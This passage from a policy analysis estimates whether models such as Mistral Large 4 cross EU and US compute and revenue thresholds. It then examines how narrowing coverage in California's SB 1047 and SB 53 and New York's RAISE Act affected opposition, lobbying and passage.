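Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published its parameters on 29 October. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Early press reports gave it 49 billion active parameters, while Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 52 billion. The number of training tokens needed to reach the EU threshold is then:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 5.2 × 10^10) ≈ 32 trillion tokens

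With 49 billion active parameters, the figure is 34 trillion tokens. Either figure is about twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Neither Mistral's model page nor the launch coverage gives a token count. The European Open Source AI Index also found no information on the pre-training data for Mistral Large 3, the company's previous large model.

The hardware offers another way to estimate the total. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If all of them ran throughout, each chip would have needed this average speed to reach 10^25:

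4,000 chips × 61 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^10 chip-seconds

10^25 ÷ (2.1 × 10^10) ≈ 4.7 × 10^14 useful operations per second

Meta's H100 chips each ran at about 4 × 10^14 operations per second when training Llama 3.1, and Blackwell chips are newer and considerably faster, so Mistral probably passed 10^25 operations. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives a slightly smaller cluster of 3,800 chips, which raises the speed each chip would have needed to reach that threshold to 5 × 10^14. It also reports three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview, which would add to the total.

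At twice the speed of Meta's chips, the cluster would have performed 1.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the model on 54 trillion tokens, more than three times Llama 3.1's total. The true operation count would be lower if Mistral used less data and left some chips idle or working on other models. But reinforcement learning may account for some of the compute, because generating the answers that the model learns from takes a lot of it.

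Mistral's classification does not depend on this model alone. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from 2024, used about twice the EU threshold. It puts the first Mistral Large at only 1.1 × 10^25, based on the cost of training and a French cloud provider's prices. If Mistral paid 10 percent more per chip-hour than Epoch AI assumed, that estimate would fall to the threshold.

Mistral's documents do not show how the EU classifies Mistral Large 4, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, Mistral could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model lags behind the most advanced ones. It ranks only fifth among models with published parameters on the general intelligence index that Lautier cites, and it trails OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a software development test. But Mistral reported better results than GPT-6 Astra on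 legal work and conceded that its model could make real cyberattacks easier, which would weaken the argument.

Below 10^25, Mistral would have only the basic duties, but it might not qualify for the open-source exemption from some of them. Its licence lets companies modify the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate agreement to sell access to it as a service. As news.at points out, this is not a conventional open-source licence.

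The American texts are easier to apply. To reach 10^26, each of Mistral's 4,000 chips would have needed to work almost twelve times as fast as Meta's for the full two months, which is implausible. The exception is SB 1047's May 2024 text, because its rule on models of similar performance could by 2026 have covered models trained with as little as about 2.5 × 10^25. Mistral Large 4 could be on either side of that figure, but Wiener removed the rule in June 2024.

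New York's June 2025 text could also have covered the model if Mistral had distilled it from a frontier model. Mistral told Journal du Net that it used much less distillation than its competitors, so it may have used some. At $1.44 per chip-hour, two months on 4,000 chips would cost about $8.4 million, above the text's $5 million minimum for distilled models. Even if the model was covered, the main duties would have applied only if Mistral had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models.

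### xAI and the revenue of its affiliates

Grok-3 alone puts xAI over every compute and cost threshold in the table. Training it would have cost about $320 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price for compute, and more than $100 million even at just over a third of that price.

The revenue tests are harder to apply to xAI because its income from AI is only part of what counts. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars a year from launches and satellite internet. xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026.

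If xAI had earned $300 million from AI in 2025 and the law counted only its own revenue, it would have been above SB 53's July threshold of $100 million but below the signed law's $500 million. It would therefore have had only basic duties in 2026. Adding SpaceX's revenue puts it well into the upper tier, although the rocket business is unrelated to Grok's risks. The same is true under New York's amended law.

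The date of SpaceX's purchase probably doesn't matter, because Musk's control of both companies had already made them affiliates.

### No revenue or no frontier model?

Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars from investors, but it may not have trained a model above 10^26 operations. If it hasn't, no American version in the table would cover it, whatever its revenue.

Epoch AI lists no Safe Superintelligence model above 10^25, but it searched for publicly disclosed models, while the American laws also count models that a company keeps to itself. At Heim and Koessler's price, a company with billions of dollars could easily afford a 10^26 run. It is therefore unknown whether these laws cover Safe Superintelligence.

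If such a laboratory has finished a 2 × 10^26 model, its lack of revenue makes a large difference to its duties under SB 53 and New York's amended law, as the table shows. A laboratory halfway through its first training run of that size would have basic duties under SB 53 but none under New York's June text, which applied only once a model was finished.

### Universities and fine-tuning firms

Epoch AI's list of developers includes no universities, and cost is a likely reason. At $1.44 per chip-hour, a university could train a model with 10^24 FLOP for about $1 million, but one with 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million. A wealthy university that trained the larger model could exceed the $500 million revenue threshold because of its tuition and hospital income.

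If the fine-tuning firm uses the hardware reports to estimate Mistral Large 4's original training compute at 10^25 FLOP, it can use up to a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, without becoming a provider in the EU. Training the model on 200 billion more tokens takes about 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, far below that limit, and would cost roughly $60,000.

If the firm cannot make a reliable estimate, a stricter classification of Mistral Large 4 would leave the firm with fewer duties. If the model poses systemic risk, the Commission's fallback threshold is again about 3.3 × 10^24, so the firm has no duties as a provider. If the model is in the lighter tier, the fallback is only 3.3 × 10^22, and the firm takes on basic duties.

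### Who can check the figures

Of the seven named companies, only Meta and DeepSeek published both the parameter counts and the number of training tokens behind their figures. Epoch AI estimated Grok-3's compute from its training time, hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had little more than Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its estimate for that model ranged from 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, to 1.0 × 10^26, the American threshold.

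Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch AI tested its method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose actual compute was 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly presumed systemic risk. The method underestimated the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, giving 2.6 × 10^25 instead of 3.8 × 10^25.

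The European Commission can get better evidence from developers' notifications, and it can designate a model that a developer fails to report. *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Listing Mistral Large 4 would settle the company's classification even if the token count stayed secret.

The Commission can also demand documents from a developer. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these requests are legally binding, and a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. Supplying a false compute figure is therefore risky, but the Commission first needs a reason to ask about the figure.

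California relies more on developers to judge whether the law covers them. SB 53's basic report does not include training compute, so a company can comply without publishing the figure that brought it under the law. A company that wrongly decides it is below 10^26 operations publishes no report, and the state may not notice unless a whistleblower or cloud provider comes forward.

### Growth past the thresholds

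Anthropic's growth shows how quickly a developer can outgrow a revenue exemption. The company said in September 2025 that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion in January to over $5 billion by August. If its monthly revenue had risen in a straight line from zero to January's rate during 2024, it would have earned about $500 million that year. Faster growth towards the end of the year would make the total smaller. Had SB 53 already been in force in 2025, Anthropic might therefore have fallen below the signed law's $500 million threshold, though probably not below the $100 million threshold in the July text. By the time the law took effect in 2026, Anthropic's revenue for the previous year was above both thresholds.

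Compute growth is less uniform. More than two years after Mistral Large 2 came out in 2024, Mistral's new flagship was probably still much closer to 10^25 than to 10^26. If Mistral's training compute had grown as fast as that of the largest developers, it would have passed 10^26 about a year after Mistral Large 2. The company had trained Mistral Large 3 on only 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips in 2025.

Mistral's next models could be much larger. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026 and told Journal du Net that it wanted a gigawatt of computing capacity, shared between customers and its own research. The cluster for Mistral Large 4 drew about 10 megawatts. If that cluster can perform 10^25 operations in two months, a research cluster with a tenth of the planned gigawatt, or 100 megawatts, could perform 10^26 in the same time.

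Such a run would make Mistral a frontier developer in California and New York, and the main duties would apply if its revenue also passed $500 million. Coverage under SB 1047's cost test or New York's June text would depend on chip prices. Running 40,000 chips for two months would cost about $84 million at $1.44 per chip-hour, which would leave Mistral exempt, but the same run would pass the $100 million threshold at prices above about $1.71.

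## What narrower coverage bought

Sponsors in California and New York narrowed their bills' coverage considerably, partly to win over opponents or a governor. This alone seems to have gained them little. Few opponents changed their position after a threshold rose, and when one did, the sponsor had usually reduced developers' duties at about the same time.

### Positions and votes

SB 1047 gained its $100 million cost test in June 2024 and a $10 million floor for fine-tuning in August. SB 53 gained a $100 million revenue test in July 2025, which had risen to $500 million by September. The table shows where the main companies and groups stood.

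| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July: would support it if amended. August: benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Not on the July list; supported it in September |
| OpenAI | Preferred federal regulation | Opposed |
| Meta | Warned that it would make California unfavourable for AI | Opposed |
| Google | Expressed concerns | No registered position |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed after the cost test | Objected to states taking the lead |
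| Y Combinator | Opposed after the cost test | No registered position |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Opposed before and after the cost test | Opposed unless amended, both before the revenue test and at $500 million |
| Encode Justice and other safety groups | Sponsored it | Sponsored it |

In August 2024, ThePrint reported the views of OpenAI, Meta and Google on SB 1047. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* named OpenAI and Meta among the most vocal opponents of SB 53, although neither had registered a position with the Assembly committee.

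The Senate votes are weak evidence that narrowing helped. The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), before Wiener added the cost test. It passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 before that bill contained any safety duties. Wiener could get a broad bill through the Senate, but he still needed the governor's signature.

Each time a sponsor narrowed coverage, the duties changed too.

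| Change in coverage | Other changes made around the same time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024: $100 million cost test | Stricter: compulsory audits from 2028, no exemption for models judged harmless. Lighter: shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls | Start-ups and investors campaigned against the bill |
| SB 1047, August 2024: $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Lighter: no Frontier Model Division, less responsibility for harm by others | Anthropic became cautiously favourable; both houses passed the bill; Newsom vetoed it |
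| SB 53, July 2025: $100 million revenue test | Stricter: audits from 2030, 24-hour reports of imminent threats, fines of up to $10 million | The committee passed it 10–0 |
| SB 53, by September 2025: $500 million revenue test | Lighter: no audits, fines of up to $1 million, risk assessments of internal use kept confidential | Anthropic supported the bill; Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, December 2025: $500 million revenue test instead of compute cost | Lighter: no ban on unsafe releases, lower fines. Added: a new state office | Hochul signed it; the state Senate passed the rewrite 58–1 |

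Anthropic moved towards support twice, each time after amendments that narrowed coverage and lightened the duties, so either change could explain its moves. Comparing California's SB 1047 with SB 53 is more useful. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 21 organisations that opposed SB 1047 outright or unless it was amended. The SB 53 text of 8 July 2025 had no cost or revenue test, so it could have covered companies that SB 1047 exempted, but it mainly required disclosure. The same committee (2025) listed only six opponents of that text.

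By 11 September, with the revenue test at $500 million, the list of opponents had grown to nine after the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation joined it. The bill with lighter duties therefore drew much less opposition despite its wider coverage, and opposition did not fall further when that coverage was narrowed.

These counts are rough. Groups had about a week to respond to each text, and the committee warned in September that some might not have updated their positions. The 2024 list also included groups with little obvious stake in frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association.

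Wiener does not appear to have lost any allies by narrowing the coverage either. All 40 supporters listed in July 2025 were still on the September list, along with 16 new ones.

### Did start-ups leave the opposition?

Much of the start-up campaign against SB 1047 came after the cost test of June 2024. If narrowing works by reassuring start-ups, that test should have had a clear effect, because few of them could spend $100 million on computing power for one model. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported on 24 June that Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, had signed an open letter against the bill with many of them. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported more than 140 signatories, some in healthcare and finance.

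Wiener replied publicly to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, start-ups claimed in one letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, which Wiener called "categorically false". The fear of prison may have come from the bill's requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but this applied only to developers of covered models.

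The reply did not persuade Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The August amendments, which included a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, did not win over the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) either. It had opposed the bill on 6 August, and on 12 September it asked Newsom to veto it.

Companies below a threshold can have good reasons to oppose a law. Start-ups that rely on larger companies' open models could still lose access to them, and any small company may expect legislators to lower the threshold later. Raising the threshold does little to address either concern.

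The National Federation of Independent Business and the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses both opposed SB 1047, but neither is listed as an opponent of SB 53. They were already absent from the list in July 2025, before the committee added the revenue test, so the bill's lighter duties are a better explanation than the test, though the bill may have had little to do with their absence.

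Thresholds may have helped sponsors recruit supporters. In 2024 a coalition of laboratories, start-ups and other groups wrote in favour of SB 1047 and stressed that it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. They could use this to answer the claim that the bill would burden small companies, though some of them might have supported it without the thresholds.

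### Did the large laboratories split from their trade associations?

Anthropic broke with the technology trade associations. In July 2024, it offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. It wanted him to remove or modify provisions including "broad pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to act against a developer before its model had caused any harm. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway" between its own version and the original. It thought the benefits now likely outweighed the costs, but it was not certain and still had concerns about some parts of the bill.

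Coverage does not explain this change well. Anthropic expected to remain at the frontier, so it had little to gain from an exemption for developers who spent less than $100 million. Its enforcement request was about how the law would treat covered developers.

In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still wanted amendments. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Anthropic said it preferred disclosure to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and already followed similar practices. It feared that, without a law, competition could tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programmes. It also welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies, so coverage played some part in its support, but most of the letter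 was about the duties the bill imposed.

The other large developers did not follow. Transformer noted in 2024 that no Big Tech company publicly supported SB 1047, and OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 53 in 2025.

A company-size threshold can even make it harder to reach agreement with large companies, because it exempts their smaller competitors. The Chamber and its allies objected to this exemption, and may have been sincere about the risk from small developers, but the companies still covered also had a commercial reason to object. The associations had already warned in July that AI companies disagreed about some of the bill's other provisions, and that legislators should avoid giving any of them a competitive advantage.

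### Do opponents object to state regulation itself?

Some opponents objected to a state regulating AI at all. In August 2024 OpenAI wanted regulation to come from the federal government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and warned that they would duplicate federal efforts.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about SB 53 in a letter to Newsom, warning of duplicate requirements at state, federal and international level, according to GovTech. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the "biggest danger" was the precedent of states taking the lead. He feared 50 sets of rules that start-ups could not afford to follow, and a higher threshold in California could not have resolved that fear.

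This explanation fits OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce better than it fits the California associations. The California Chamber and TechNet had opposed SB 1047 outright, but they were willing to accept SB 53 with amendments and gave Wiener a detailed list of the ones they wanted. Their position had softened before he added any revenue test.

A company can prefer federal law and still support a state bill, as Anthropic did with SB 53 because advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Some companies may have disliked the duties themselves but found it easier to criticise a patchwork of state laws. Readers cannot tell from their public letters which objection mattered more to them.

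### One veto and one signature

Wiener narrowed SB 1047 twice, and Newsom still vetoed it. The narrowing may even have made the bill easier to criticise, since one of Newsom's objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, even though its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This suggests that limited coverage was not his decisive objection to SB 1047.

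SB 53 and SB 1047 differed much more in their duties than in their coverage. SB 53 has neither SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models nor its shutdown requirement. For a newly trained model, SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation always exceeded $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Newsom also had political reasons to accept the second bill. The committee presented SB 53 as carrying out his own working group's recommendations, and his earlier veto message had said that a California-only approach to regulation might well be justified. The revenue test, which exempted smaller companies, may also have helped, because he had worried about harming innovation. But the lighter duties and the link to his working group better explain the different result.

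Members of Congress had also pressured him in 2024. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had improved SB 1047 but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design.

New York's RAISE Act is the best case for the claim that narrower coverage helps a bill become law. In the final deal, the sponsors got back some of the duties in their bill but not its compute-cost test, Route Fifty reported. So Governor Hochul was willing to give way on some duties while keeping California's coverage. But she had copied almost all of California's law, so the revenue test may have mattered to her mainly as part of a common standard.

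### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee that supports industry-friendly candidates, began opposing the congressional run of Assemblymember Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Hochul and the legislature agreed to narrow the act the following month, but the committee kept campaigning against him until the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026.

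Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that the committee's funders include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Bores was the only candidate the committee had opposed by then, and it spent more on his race than on any other. Groups that favoured AI safety spent more than twice as much to support him.

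| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $8 million | Opposing Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network that Anthropic indirectly funds | More than $13 million | Supporting Bores |
| You Can Push Back, funded by crypto executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | Supporting Bores |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | $2.5 million | Supporting Bores |
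| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | At least $10 million | Supporting Micah Lasher |

Bores lost to Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, about 35 to 39 percent with most votes counted. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts total spending by super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, at $27 million.

The result does not show that Leading the Future defeated Bores. Lasher had worked for Hochul and for the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler, and both endorsed him. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 percent when the committee entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote. The committee's attacks brought Bores national attention and helped attract money from its opponents, although late spending by his supporters may also have raised his chances.

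The committee may have wanted to warn other politicians as much as to defeat Bores. Transformer compares its approach to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. If that was the aim, the RAISE Act's exact coverage hardly mattered. Bores was also running on proposals that went well beyond the law, including independent safety tests and a tax on AI use, so Leading the Future had reasons to oppose him however the RAISE Act was amended.

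Lasher's victory was not a clear endorsement of the industry's position either. In his victory speech, he promised not to take cues from the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

### The price of a conceded figure

After California settled on a $500 million revenue threshold, legislators in New York and Illinois copied the figure without examining the reasons for it. The figure also appears in the federal discussion draft of June 2026, which would also preempt state laws. Some of the duties that Wiener gave up have been easier to restore than a lower threshold. Illinois required independent audits in 2026, a year after he dropped them from SB 53, and New York set a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, but neither state lowered the revenue threshold.

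Strengthening duties may be easier than lowering a threshold, because a new requirement adds to work that covered companies already do. A lower threshold brings in companies that had no such duties before and gives them a reason to join the opposition. A sponsor who agrees to narrower coverage to pass a first bill may therefore find that concession unusually hard to reverse.

Another drawback of narrower coverage is that large companies can gain influence over the rest of the text. They have the most at stake and can afford to lobby, while exempt companies have less reason to follow the details. Route Fifty reported that SB 53 became law after significant changes requested by powerful AI developers. Comparing the September text with the July 2025 requests from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and their allies shows how many of those requests were adopted.

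| Request in July 2025 | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Base coverage on a model's risk instead of the developer's size | No; the main duties depended on $500 million in revenue |
| Do not give the Attorney General unchecked power to change coverage | Yes; a state department would only advise |
| Require less detail in published safety plans | Yes |
| Let developers use existing model cards | Yes |
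| Limit catastrophic risk to single incidents and exclude publicly available information | Yes |
| Add an intent standard for false statements | Partly; good-faith, reasonable statements were exempt |
| Do not define contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Yes; contractors lost protection |
| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | No |
| Clarify who is responsible for models that others modify | No, according to the associations |

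The final text cut whistleblower protection for contractors further than the associations had asked. They had suggested a separate definition that would still have protected contractors who reported dangers, but the amendments removed contractors altogether. As a result, the bill does not protect outside auditors and red-teamers as whistleblowers.

The associations won much of what they wanted on duties and lost on coverage. But they made their requests before the committee added a revenue test, and Anthropic had already influenced SB 1047 in 2024. Narrower coverage may have strengthened the influence large developers already had, but they would probably have shaped both bills even if smaller companies had stayed covered.
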